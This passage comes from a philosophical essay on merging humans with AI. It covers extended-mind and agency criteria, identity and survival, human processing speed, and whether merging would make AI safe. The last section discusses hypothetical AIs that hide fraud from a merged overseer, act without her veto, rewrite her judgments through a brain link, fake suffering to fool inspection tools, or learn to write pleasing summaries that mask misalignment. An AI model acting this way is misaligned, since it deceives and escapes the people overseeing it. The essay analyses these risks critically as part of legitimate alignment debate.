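Other critics worry more about what the person stops doing. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, argue that generative AI is likely to substitute for students' mental activity and make them passive. *Doom Researching* similarly distinguishes a researcher who has an AI convert a unit from one who lets it determine which questions matter. The parity principle alone can't separate these cases, since deciding which questions matter would certainly count as thinking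 if it happened in the head. The system as a whole can therefore do more thinking while the person in it does less.

### Reasons, goals and vetoes

To determine who is in charge of a merged system, it may be better to look at how its actions come about than at where its boundaries lie. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza take this approach to moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that a person controls an action, in the sense needed for responsibility, if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. The mechanism responds to reasons if it recognizes them in a way that makes sense and would lead her to act differently in at least some situations where she had good reason to. It is her own if she has come to see herself as the source of what it produces and as someone others can fairly hold responsible for it.

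Fischer and Ravizza build on an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a device in a man's brain that will make him vote for a certain candidate if he is about to vote for the other one. The man votes for the surgeon's candidate on his own, so the device never intervenes. Fischer and Ravizza say that he is responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted differently, because his own thinking produced it. By this reasoning, an AI that could take over Ruth's decisions does not make them any less hers until it takes one over.

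Fischer and Ravizza were not writing about AI, but their idea can easily be turned into a test of whether changing one of a person's reasons would change what that person does. Ruth would probably turn the job down if her father fell ill, so her decision responds to her reasons. An AI planner might do better than Ruth on this part of the test, since it could notice reasons she had overlooked. But a conscientious accountant could notice them too without being part of Ruth's mind, so doing well on this part of the test does not show that the planner is part of her mind.

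Everything therefore depends on whether the mechanism is her own, and Fischer and Ravizza's criterion for that is rather easy to meet. A woman might sincerely regard an AI planner as part of herself without knowing how it works. It would be unfair to exclude the planner for that reason alone, since she doesn't know how her brain works either. But she could have the same attitude toward a planner that secretly served its manufacturer, so the criterion needs a further condition about how she came to accept the planner.

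That condition might be shared goals. The planner seems to be part of Ruth if it works toward what she wants, but if it works toward what its manufacturer wants, she seems to be part of the manufacturer's system. This condition excludes a planner that serves someone else, but it still counts too much as part of her. A superintelligence that simply did what Ruth wanted would have no goals except hers, yet it would be serving her rather than merging with her. Shared goals may therefore be necessary for an enhanced person, but they cannot be sufficient for a merger.

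When an AI helps to form a person's goals, it is also hard to say whose goals they are. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) places activities such as drawing and writing with generative AI between work that a person directs from within and work that extends into outside tools. A novelist might accept an AI's next sentence, like where it leads, and then want the story to go that way. The wish is hers, but she would not have had it without the AI. Ruth's AI could likewise describe the new city so attractively that she came to want the move. To decide whether that goal was hers, we would have to know how she acquired it and whether she would keep it if she knew this too.

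Some would accept a weaker standard, that a person stays in charge as long as she can refuse. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet defended a version of this in the 1980s. He found that brain activity began to build up before volunteers were aware of deciding to move a hand, and suggested that they could still cancel the movement in the last moments. Other researchers dispute what he measured. But if he was right, a person can control an action she did not consciously start, and she might also be able to control one that an AI starts.

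A veto is only effective if the person holding it understands what she is refusing, has time to refuse it, and changes what happens next by doing so. The British monarch can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and the monarch does not decide what the laws are. Whoever drafts the proposals can also get around a refusal by resubmitting the same one with a few changes. A veto can therefore prevent some disasters without giving its holder much say in anything else.

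### What happens when one part is gone

Clark and Chalmers mention another sign that something belongs to a system. They write that removing the outside device will lower performance, just as removing part of the brain would. For a merger, the test should be applied to both the human and the AI. If the human can carry on much as before without the AI, then the AI was a convenience. If the AI had nearly all of the computing power, it might carry on much as before without the human, who would then have contributed little.

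Ruth may come to depend on the AI more over time. On the first day, she could make the decision almost as well without it. After twenty years, she might no longer know how to compare two jobs. New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about this kind of vulnerability, because a power cut could leave people without the online services they depend on. Greater dependence makes the AI look more like part of her mind, but it is odd to call this enhancement when it also leaves her less capable without the AI.

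*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that the harm of losing an AI that a person reasons with doesn't depend on who is right about the extended mind. Even if the AI only supports her reasoning from outside, disrupting it while she is using it needs a justification in proportion to the damage. This is sensible, but it also shows why the effects of removing something are a poor guide to whether it is part of a mind. Taking away a blind man's dog would need a justification too, and people stop thinking when their hearts stop even though the heart does none of the thinking.

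### When two agents form a third

Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to understand a new joint agent in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, a group is an agent if it has its own beliefs and goals and reliably acts on those beliefs to achieve those goals. It can do this without a brain or a stream of consciousness, but it needs some way of keeping its beliefs consistent, which can make them differ from its members' beliefs.

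Three judges might have to decide whether a builder owes a client damages, which he does only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. The first judge believes both. The second believes the contract was valid but the builder kept to it. The third believes he broke its terms but it was never valid. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, and two accept that he broke it, but only one thinks he should pay. If the court decides each question by majority vote and then draws the conclusion, it will make him pay even though most of its judges think he shouldn't.

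List and Pettit argue that any group that wants to stay consistent will sometimes have to do something like this. The group's view is then not simply the majority view, so we can't predict what it will do by counting how many members hold each view. By the same standard, a person and an AI would form a joint agent if they regularly revised their plans to fit a shared set of beliefs and goals, even if neither would have reached those plans alone. A person who occasionally asks an AI a question would not meet this standard.

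A joint agent doesn't have to replace the agents in it, though. The judges still have their own opinions and their own lives. So if Karl and his AI formed a joint agent, Karl could still be a human agent with a mind of his own. The more important question for him would be how much he could influence the joint agent, since he may have little influence, like a judge who is outvoted for years.

### Schneider's case against merging

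None of these criteria determines whether a person would survive merging with AI, and the philosopher Susan Schneider thinks they might not. In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), she imagines someone adding one chip to improve working memory, another years later to connect to the internet, and then more and more. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She takes the technology seriously, and in *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), Turner and Schneider expect AI to change the brain's abilities as well as the outside world.

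Her first worry is that chips may be unable to support consciousness. If so, replacing the parts of the brain that produce it would end a person's life as a conscious being, even if the person went on talking as usual. Her second worry is that, even if chips can support consciousness, the resulting conscious being might be someone else.

*Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, develops the second worry. If a person is essentially her brain, she can't survive its replacement. Many supporters of merging, including Kurzweil, think that a person is a pattern, like the shape that water keeps as it rushes past rocks. Schneider objects with an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. The hero has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android, expecting to wake up healthy. Instead he gets up from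 the scanner as ill as before, while the android goes off to live his life.

Jake and the android have the same pattern at the moment of the scan, but they are two people. Schneider concludes that sameness of pattern can't be enough to make someone the same person. Supporters of the pattern view could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. This would give the right result for Jake, who leaves the laboratory in his original body, but it would mean that nobody survives being uploaded.

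In a Financial Times article, Schneider makes a similar argument using a science-fiction story, *Learning to Be Me* (Egan, 1995). In the story, nearly everybody has a small computer in their head, called the jewel, that learns to imitate their brain. A device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and corrects the jewel whenever they differ. When people reach their early thirties, surgeons usually give the jewel control of the body and later throw the brain away.

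The narrator puts this off for years because he is afraid it will kill him. Two months before his operation, he decides to order some apples and then watches his hands order pineapples. He eventually realizes that he is the jewel. The teacher has broken down, so his wishes no longer match those of the brain, which has controlled the body all along. He had felt in control only because the teacher kept adjusting what he wanted. After the operation he takes over the body, and the man whose life it was spends his last week helpless inside it.

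Schneider argues that even if the jewel worked perfectly, it would exist alongside the brain, so it is implausible that a person's consciousness would "magically transfer" to it when the brain was destroyed. *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"* quotes this passage. Schneider thinks it is more likely that people who have their brains removed kill themselves without realizing it.

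The story is also a good test of the criteria for agency. The jewel felt that it was acting when it was not, so feeling in control does not prove that one is in control. Before the teacher failed, surgeons could have removed the jewel, or connected it to the body and removed the brain, without changing how the man behaved. The removal test alone would therefore imply that neither mattered, even though the brain controlled everything he did.

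As an argument against merging, however, it covers only replacement, because the jewel copies a brain and then replaces it without adding any new ability. In TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019), Schneider said that replacing parts of the brain with a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact". She worries about replacing a large part of a normally working brain. She admits that any limit, whether 15 or 75 percent, would seem arbitrary. Her concern can still be valid without an exact limit, just as day differs from night without an exact moment of change, but without one, people could pass the point of no return and not notice.

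### The reply from psychological theories

Psychological theories of identity give the best reply. According to these theories, people survive if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, with each stage causing the next, whatever they are made of. Jake's case is a problem for these theories because there are two candidates for being him. Chalmers mentions one solution, the closest-continuer theory, in which a person survives as whoever is most closely related to their earlier self. This would be the man on the table if he is still alive, and the upload if he isn't. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on whether someone else exists.

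Derek Parfit proposed a more radical solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought we should care about the continuity itself rather than identity, and that two future people could both have that continuity even if neither was strictly identical to the original. On his view, the android gives Jake much of what he wanted from survival, though the Jake who still has the tumor may find little comfort in this.

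A gradual merger avoids the problem of two candidates. When Ines replaces her planning, nobody else is left who could claim to be the real Ines. She changes, but so does everyone between the ages of six and sixty. Egan's narrator notices this too, reflecting that his earlier selves are as good as dead and that he hardly minds.

This is a strong reply to the idea that leaving the brain must be fatal, but a weaker one to the worry about too many changes. If survival only requires each stage to be closely connected to the one before, Ines could change in small steps into a system that shares none of her memories or values, and she would have survived only in name. If survival requires the later person to have a good deal in common with the earlier one, radical enhancement is as dangerous as Schneider fears, whatever the material. Chalmers leans toward a psychological view, but is unsure enough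 that he would hesitate before undergoing an upload that destroyed his brain.

### The three cases compared

Here are the results for Ruth, Karl and Ines, with survival in the last row.

| Criterion | Ruth consults an AI | Karl accepts or rejects its plans | Ines feels as a human and plans with AI modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity and trust | Human with a tool | Unclear whose mind is extended | AI modules are part of her mind |
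| Control that responds to the person's reasons | Human | Mostly the AI | Human, if the planner responds to what she cares about |
| Source of goals | Human | Depends on what the AI aims for | Human |
| Effective veto | Human | Human, if he understands the plans | Human, within the plans she sees |
| Removing either part | Human with a tool | AI with a human component | Neither part works alone |
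| Group agency | No joint agent | Joint agent, if the AI learns from refusals | One agent, not a group |
| Survival | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Ruth's case is easy because she asks the questions and judges the answers. It would become harder if she stopped judging them, even if the hardware stayed the same.

The criteria conflict most in Karl's case. He can signal his decision but not his reason for it. If he rejects the job because he wants to stay near his sick father, the AI learns only that he said no, and may propose the same job again with a better flat. If it learned from many refusals that his father mattered to him, and changed its plans accordingly, he and the AI might form a joint agent. But an engineer could set the answer permanently to yes, and the AI would keep arranging Karl's life without him. Nyholm (2023) distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that enables them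 "to behave in artificially intelligent ways", and Karl's case seems closer to the second.

Karl's veto is the best evidence that he is still in charge. It would be weak evidence if he approved plans he didn't understand, so the control criterion and the removal test should count for more here. In the basic design, he is more like a human component of an AI system than a person with an enhanced mind. That would change if he could give his reasons and suggest plans of his own.

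Ines is in a better position than she appears to be. Her modules do far more of the work than Ruth's AI does, but they have no goals without her feelings, and her feelings can't produce a plan without the modules. Neither part is an agent on its own, unlike the members of List and Pettit's groups, so she is best described as a single agent with parts from two sources. She is close to an enhanced person as long as the planner screens plans by her own standard. If it doesn't, she can refuse every plan she sees and still never learn of the one she would have wanted.

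The cases rank differently when judged by survival. Although Karl has the weakest claim to be running his own life, he still has his whole brain, so he survives on any theory that allows people to survive at all. Ines has a better claim to be running hers, but if biological theories of identity are right, the woman who was uploaded did not survive.

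## Whether the human part would still contribute

Karl survives on any theory of identity, but Musk and Altman promise more than survival. They want people to stay relevant. Karl's AI could keep running his affairs even if his answer were fixed at yes. A merger keeps someone relevant only if her brain changes what she and the AI achieve together, and if that change is worth the time it takes.

### The brain's share of a hybrid

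Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued in *The Artilect War* (2005) that merging people with computers would be pointless. A computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would contribute little compared with the electronic part. The resulting mind would be almost the same as an AI with no human in it.

Kurzweil came to a similar conclusion, even though he favors merging. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended that people keep up with machines through genetic engineering and a direct connection between brain and computer. Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, agreed that machine intelligence was accelerating. He called the direct connection "reasonable, desirable and inevitable", in a passage that Molloy (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, copied to a mailing list. But he expected the connection, like Licklider's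 partnership, to be enough only temporarily, keeping people level with AI for just a couple of extra decades.

The human part's contribution is better measured by how much the result would change if that part did something different than by its processing power. A small part can change the result a great deal, as a rudder changes a ship's course.

De Garis's conclusion also depends on what the electronic part is like. If a woman had an exocortex that worked like her own cortex and had learned from it for years, most of her mind might be electronic and still have her values and ways of thinking. The same would not be true of a giant planning program attached to her brain. His argument is therefore much stronger against linking a brain to an ordinary AI, where the brain's slowness is a more serious problem than its size.

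### What a slow part does to a fast system

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a slow step limits the speed of a whole process. If a share *h* of the work has to run at human speed and an AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole job runs 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times as fast as it would with a person working alone.

Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 hours, and an AI can do any part of it 1,000 times faster. The AI alone needs one hour. If the person has to do 1% of the work, she needs 10 hours for her part and the AI needs slightly less than one for the rest, so together they take about 11 hours.

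| Share of the work at human speed | Person's time | AI's time | Total time | Speed compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours | 500 times |
| 1% | 10 hours | 0.99 hours | 11 hours | 91 times |
| 10% | 100 hours | 0.9 hours | 101 hours | 10 times |

A person who does 1% of the work makes the system about eleven times slower than the AI would be alone. A better AI would barely help, because even if it did its part instantly, the person's share would still take ten hours, making the pair at most 100 times faster than the person alone.

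This calculation assumes that the AI stops and waits. It could instead work on other projects, which would waste less of its capacity but wouldn't finish this project any sooner. It could also guess the person's decision, carry on, and go back if it was wrong. That would save a lot of time if it usually guessed right, but it would need her less as its guesses improved.

The calculation also leaves out quality. Amdahl's law shows how much including the person slows the work, but whether she is worth including depends on what she adds. Her ten hours would be worthwhile if they turned a bad plan into a good one.

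### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and the neuroscientist Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game of Twenty Questions, a good guesser can single out one thing from about a million with 20 such answers, or 20 bits. The other player took a few seconds to think of that thing, so their rate was 10 bits per second or less.

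Typing allows a more careful estimate. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of information on average, much less than the size of the alphabet suggests. The typist therefore handles about 10 bits per second. She also relies on that predictability, and slows down sharply when typing random letters. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard she hits each key, because it doesn't affect the text.

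Perhaps her fingers limit her speed. To test this, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information first and move later. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds before making any of the solving moves, which comes to 11.8 bits per second.

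Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorized 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. Elite players of the computer game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, so roughly one bit in a hundred million affects what a person does.

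### Objections to the estimate

The figure depends on what researchers count. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when researchers count its sounds and about 13 when they count its words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites estimates of 18 for text and 52 for cognition in general. A safer estimate is that people handle between a few bits and a few tens of bits per second. The difference hardly matters for Musk's argument, because he hopes for a link that carries a million bits per second.

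Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* reports that, in their view, movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information that passes through a person. But Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain’s information* (2025).

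Paradromics, a company that develops BCIs, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, gives each group ten possible positions, and records them ten times a second. But the calculation treats every position as equally likely, a mistake that Zheng and Meister avoid with the typist. Someone who is halfway through a step will almost certainly finish it, so her next posture carries much less information than the estimate implies. The true rate could still be well above 10 bits per second. The extra information would add little to a merger, though, because an AI that is planning its human partner's career has little use for how she keeps her balance.

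A more relevant objection is that people might think faster than they can act. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that every measurement so far comes from people acting through a natural body. These measurements don't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, but whether one exists is still unknown.

Zheng and Meister think that people who believe in such a stream are fooling themselves. We see very little detail away from the center of our gaze, but a room seems sharp and colorful to its edges because we can look at any part of it. In the same way, we could think any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if we were having them all. Meister told The Transmitter, in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, since the rates of perceiving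 and acting match. The speedcubing result supports him but doesn't entirely exclude a faster stream, because the cuber still had to remember what he saw and act on it before anyone could measure it.

Nobody knows why people are so slow. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second at its usual firing rate, and the brain has billions of them, so a shortage of neurons probably isn't the reason. Zheng and Meister discuss the idea that brains first evolved to steer animals toward food. An animal can be in only one place and needs to choose only one direction, and humans may have inherited this way of handling one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

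### What a faster cable would change

If the estimate is roughly right, Musk is trying to fix the wrong part of the system. A link that carried a megabit per second could transmit in one second what a person produces in about 28 hours at 10 bits per second, so it would be idle nearly all the time. Zheng and Meister call the belief that our thoughts are much richer than we can express "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

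Jiang expects more electrodes to reduce errors and shorten the path from intention to action, which would greatly help people who cannot speak or move and whose devices are still slower than ordinary speech. But a person also has to form the intention, choose it over others and confirm it. Once the device is fast enough, these steps take up most of the time, and each additional electrode helps less.

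The same problem arises in the other direction. An AI could send a 10,000-word plan to someone's implant in a fraction of a second, but she would need about 18 minutes to read it even at the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's table. Musk might reply that an implant could write the plan straight into her memory. Jiang doubts this would work for physical skills, because a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain would fit that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, not someone else's. He leaves open whether facts and ideas could be written in directly. If they could, a person might learn faster, but she would still have to think about what she had learned.

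A very wide link could also send the AI things the user never decided to say, such as a flash of irritation, a word she considered and rejected, or a movement she prepared and then canceled. The AI could learn a lot about her from these signals. But as Jiang emphasizes, decoding a person's state doesn't mean she has expressed it, because she hasn't chosen it or agreed to stand by it. She would contribute to the AI's work roughly as a patient with a fever contributes to a doctor's diagnosis, by providing evidence.

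The cable argument is weaker against an exocortex. The device would exchange signals with the cortex long before they became a decision or a sentence, and the 10-bit limit applies only to the final output, so the exchange could be very fast. But if the brain still had to make each final decision one at a time, the whole system could decide no faster than the brain. Letting the exocortex make those decisions too would remove the delay, but it would also remove much of the reason for including the brain.

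### Why competitors would drop the human part

Suppose a storm closes a port, and two shipping companies have to find new routes for their cargo. Both use the same AI, but the first company lets it act by itself, while the second has a merged manager who handles 1% of the work. With the numbers from the illustration, the first company has its new routes after one hour and the second after eleven. By then, the first has booked the free berths in the other ports.

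After losing enough cargo this way, the second company has to speed up. It can cut the manager's share to 0.1% and then to nothing, or it can keep her and tell her to approve whatever the AI proposes. If the AI produces a 10,000-word plan every minute, she can read about one in 18. Her job is then ceremonial, even if her title and salary stay the same. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it, because a company that refused to do it would lose business to the ones that did. Bostrom similarly thinks uploads might have to buy modules they don't want.

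Zheng and Meister note that roads, bridges and intersections are designed for creatures that process 10 bits per second. They expect that once the last human driver retires, engineers can rebuild them for machines that process thousands of bits per second, and people should then stay off the roads, as snails should stay off the highway. StarCraft tournaments have kept people in the game by slowing the machines to a rate of action that people can sustain. This works because the organizers control the rules and everyone there wants a contest. A freight company would have little reason to slow its machines for human drivers, because its customers want their goods delivered.

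Competition can displace workers that are still able to do useful work, as happened to horses in Britain. The country had 3.25 million horses in 1901, many of them plowing fields and pulling wagons, and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observes that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

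But the argument holds only if speed matters, the AI does the job about as well without the person, and nothing prevents companies from removing her. Speed often doesn't matter much. A builder who has to wait weeks for concrete to harden loses almost nothing if the plans take eleven hours rather than one. The best evidence on whether the AI does about as well alone comes from chess results and workplace experiments. People can make rules that keep the manager in her job, but the rules would not make her more useful.

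### Ability and authority

People who say they want to stay relevant might mean that they want their abilities to improve the result, or that they want a say in what happens. A person can have one without the other. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still refuse an operation, and a ship's captain can ignore a navigator who knows the waters better than anyone else on board.

Competition from machines directly threatens roles that depend on ability. If a machine navigates better, the captain has no professional reason to keep the navigator. Authority is more durable because it can rest on law or property, neither of which requires skill. A six-year-old can inherit a shipping company, but she will depend on her guardians to tell her what is going on, and they could run the company for their own benefit without her noticing. People who held authority over a superintelligence but could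 not follow its work would be in much the same position.

This distinction helps in judging three replies to the competition argument. Supporters of merging can say that people need only choose the goals, that laws or the AI itself will protect the human role, or that people can become faster.

### Choosing goals with a few bits

Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of about a thousand, and 20 are enough for one out of a million, so a person can direct a lot of work with very little information. Jiang describes a skilled solver of the Rubik's cube who makes only a few decisions per second, such as which face to turn, while practiced movements and the mechanics of the cube take care of the rest. Similarly, two people who know each other well can settle a complicated matter in a few words.

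A woman could likewise tell an AI to work on pancreatic cancer before baldness. It would take her a few seconds and could determine what the AI did for years. If she spent ten minutes setting the goals of the 1,000-hour project and the AI did everything else, the project would take about an hour and ten minutes. A rival who left her out would save only those ten minutes. Most companies could accept that delay, so competition wouldn't necessarily eliminate a human part this small.

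This is the best of the three replies, but it has limits. If the AI worked a million times faster than a person, it could do the whole project alone in under four seconds, and ten minutes would again be a very long wait. A short instruction also works only if the AI can fill in what it leaves out, such as how much risk patients should bear in trials. The AI would have to infer this from what it knew about her, and the more it knew, the less each new instruction would add.

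Besides, if a person only has to provide a few bits to choose goals, she can do that by talking to an AI that serves her, and connecting it to her brain gains her nothing essential. The reply is a good argument for human influence over AI but a weak one for merging.

### Protecting the human role

A government could require a human to approve certain decisions, as many already require a doctor to sign a prescription. If the rule covered all competitors, none could gain an advantage by leaving people out. But a company that could move its AI to a country without the rule would still have a reason to do so. The rule also couldn't ensure that the human contributed much, because the shipping manager could comply by approving every plan without reading it.

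Property might protect people without requiring them to do anything. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that we should worry less about AI systems' goals and more about whether they obey laws that protect our property. Younger workers could in theory seize the savings of the retired, but they don't, and people might live on their wealth in the same way among law-abiding AI systems. But an AI much smarter than its owners could persuade them into one bad but legal deal after another until they had little left. Someone would also have to enforce the laws against very capable machines.

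Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, offers another kind of protection. An aligned AI might include people in its work because they want to take part. In the same way, a father baking a cake lets his small daughter stir the batter because she enjoys it, although he would finish sooner without her. There is nothing wrong with this, but she is in the kitchen because he wants her there, and the cake would be just as good without her help.

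All of these protections could work for a time, and some might last, but they protect income, a right to decide, or a pleasant activity. Hanson's retired people don't need an implant to live comfortably, but they don't contribute to production, so they fall short of the relevance that Musk and Altman have in mind.

### Speeding up the human part

If the human part is too slow, the obvious remedy is to make it faster. In the illustration, a person who did her 1% of the work ten times faster would need one hour, and the pair would finish in two hours rather than eleven. That saves nine hours, while speeding up the AI could save at most one.

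Speeding up conscious thought may be impossible in a living brain. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that nature seems to have put a speed limit on conscious thought and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He adds that we don't know why the limit exists, so it's hard to be sure either way. Engineers can't remove a limit they don't understand, but they also can't rule out that it has a simple cause.

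Jiang gives a reason to think that the limit is fundamental. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but their rhythms have hardly changed. This may be because the brain has to keep time with the muscles, which work at about the same speed in all mammals. A brain that formed intentions a thousand times faster than the body could carry them out would need different timing from what it evolved with. Jiang thinks modest gains are more likely.

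Engineers could also speed up a brain by replacing its slow parts with AI modules, but the person would be making room for more AI, as Ines did when she bought a planner. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992) that people could keep up with machines in a digital world only by turning into something very different from humans. Someone who did this would stay relevant, but she would lose much of the self she had hoped to keep.

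An upload that ran a thousand times faster would do her 1% of the project in about 36 seconds and would no longer hold anyone up. But she would have gained that speed by enhancing herself rather than by joining an AI, and she would match the AI only in speed. A weak chess player given a thousand times as long to think about each move will play better, but she will still overlook anything she doesn't know how to look for.

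## Whether merging would make AI safe

A human who adds little to an AI's work might still be worth keeping in the system if her presence made the AI safe. Musk has defended Neuralink this way since its early days. Shen (2017) quotes a tweet in which Musk said the company's aspiration was "to avoid AI becoming other". Shen takes "other" to mean something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that tries to wipe out humanity. Musk also told Axios that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI.

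### The case for safety

Musk's simplest argument for merging is that an AI that was part of us would share our interests, so nobody would have to control it or fear it as a separate party. According to Muskwiki, an unofficial site that collects his statements, he put it in 2019 as "if you cannot beat them, join them".

His other argument is that AI could learn more from us about what we want. Muskwiki also quotes him saying in 2024 that people could "better align collective human will with AI" if they could output information much faster. He was extending his comparison of slow humans to trees, which are hard to serve because nobody can find out what they want.

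Neither remark explains what engineers would build. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a collection of arguments by the blogger niplav, describes several possible designs. Niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment and could find no clear published account of how merging would work. In one design, an AI shows a woman possible outcomes, such as two ways of rebuilding a flooded town. A brain-computer interface reads how much she wants each one, and the AI looks for ways to bring about her favorite. In another, she follows the AI's reasoning as it happens and intervenes if it starts to hide something. In a third, the AI handles only short-term steps and people do all the long-term planning, on the theory that this is where an AI's goals are most likely to go wrong.

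Together, these designs make a respectable case for merging. The AI would take its goals from a person's reactions, she would see its plans before it acted on them, and it would have no long-term plans except hers. This would help because people struggle to describe what they value in enough detail for a machine to follow.

The claim about shared interests is the weakest part of the argument. Musk describes digital superintelligence as a "tertiary layer" of the mind, above the cortex and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion. The cortex is cleverer than the limbic system and still serves it, so perhaps a superintelligence would serve both. But as niplav objects, those two layers are not like two agents with different goals. They grew in one body and die with it, so neither could gain anything by getting rid of the other. An AI trained in a data center did not grow in its user's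 body, and copies of it could outlive the user.

### If the AI is aligned, and if it isn't

Suppose Ruth can connect her brain to a superintelligence that is already aligned. Shulman (2023), replying to the online post *We have to Upgrade*, points out that an AI trying to help her would understand her very well from speech alone. Ruth might still want to merge for other reasons, but merging would not make her any safer.

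Now suppose the AI is not aligned. Shulman says that an AI you don't trust shouldn't be given read-write access to human brains. niplav argues that an AI that pursues a goal as far as it can has a reason to remove anything that might stop it, including a merged human who can change its plans. For example, a company might merge a manager with an AI that maximizes profits. If she would veto any plan involving fraud, the AI could expect higher profits without her veto, so it might hide the fraud or act without her. If the link could write to her brain, the AI might make fraud seem acceptable to her so that she would approve the plan.

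People have a lot of practice resisting manipulation through speech, because other people have always tried it. The brain probably has no comparable defense against hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. A read-only link would avoid that danger, but the AI could still influence its supervisor through what she looked at. In niplav's example, the AI changes its own network so that her inspection tools seem to show that it is suffering because it can't interact freely with the world.

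An unaligned AI could exploit a merger with humans, and an aligned AI would be safe without one. This dilemma depends on how capable the AI is when someone connects it to a brain, not on when superhuman AI arrives.

There are cases in between, because alignment comes in degrees and not every AI pursues a single goal as far as it can. An AI might be roughly on Ruth's side, unsure of what she wants and willing to let her correct it. A link could help that AI learn faster, but it would add only speed, since Ruth could give the same corrections by typing. If the link makes her twice as good at supervising, that advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. Mainly for this reason, niplav remained skeptical after collecting the arguments, though the arguments raised niplav's estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment by about half. Research into how AI systems reach their outputs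 seemed to niplav a better investment.

### Growing the AI with its user

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes connecting people to a weak AI first to avoid the dilemma. In his slides he asks, "Can we actually align something 1000x smarter than us?" and answers, "Start with 1x."

McConaghy describes the steps in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. A person would begin with a silicon co-processor with perhaps a tenth of her brain's computing power. Her brain would constantly correct it through the interface, much as human ratings train a chatbot, except that she would do all the training herself, in real time. As the bandwidth improved, the co-processor would grow to match her brain's power, then to twice that, and eventually to a thousand times. He hopes it would feel like part of her throughout, as a bicycle does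 to its rider. When she was dying at 90, she could discard her brain like a fingernail clipping and carry on in silicon.

At first the AI would not have to be fully aligned, because it would be too weak to do much harm and its user would understand its mistakes well enough to correct them. Suppose Ruth's co-processor starts by sorting her messages. If it hides one her sister sent, it learns from Ruth's annoyance. Years later it makes thousands of investments for her every day, and she sees only a summary. By then, her brain would react the same way to an AI that cared about her interests as to one that had learned to write pleasing summaries, so her feedback would not show which one she had.

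McConaghy suggests a similar limit himself. He expects feedback to work until the co-processor is about as powerful as the brain, or perhaps two to five times as powerful. After that, the co-processor might feel to its user like herself, or more like a child she could guide but not control. He concedes that it would claim to be her either way, and that it might be pretending.

His interviewer, Jim Rutt, objected that a malevolent AI might use a BCI to hack people, since it could act on their neurons directly instead of persuading them with words and images. McConaghy replied that the co-processor would have a much wider connection to the brain than to the outside world, which should keep it aligned, and that if it really was you, it would make no sense to say that it had hacked you. But a wider connection also gives the AI more influence over the brain. If Ruth and her co-processor agree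 about everything after ten years, she could not tell whether she had trained it or it had trained her. In his slides, McConaghy rejects the idea of keeping an AI in a cage because "humans are gullible", but his own plan also relies on a human to supervise the AI.

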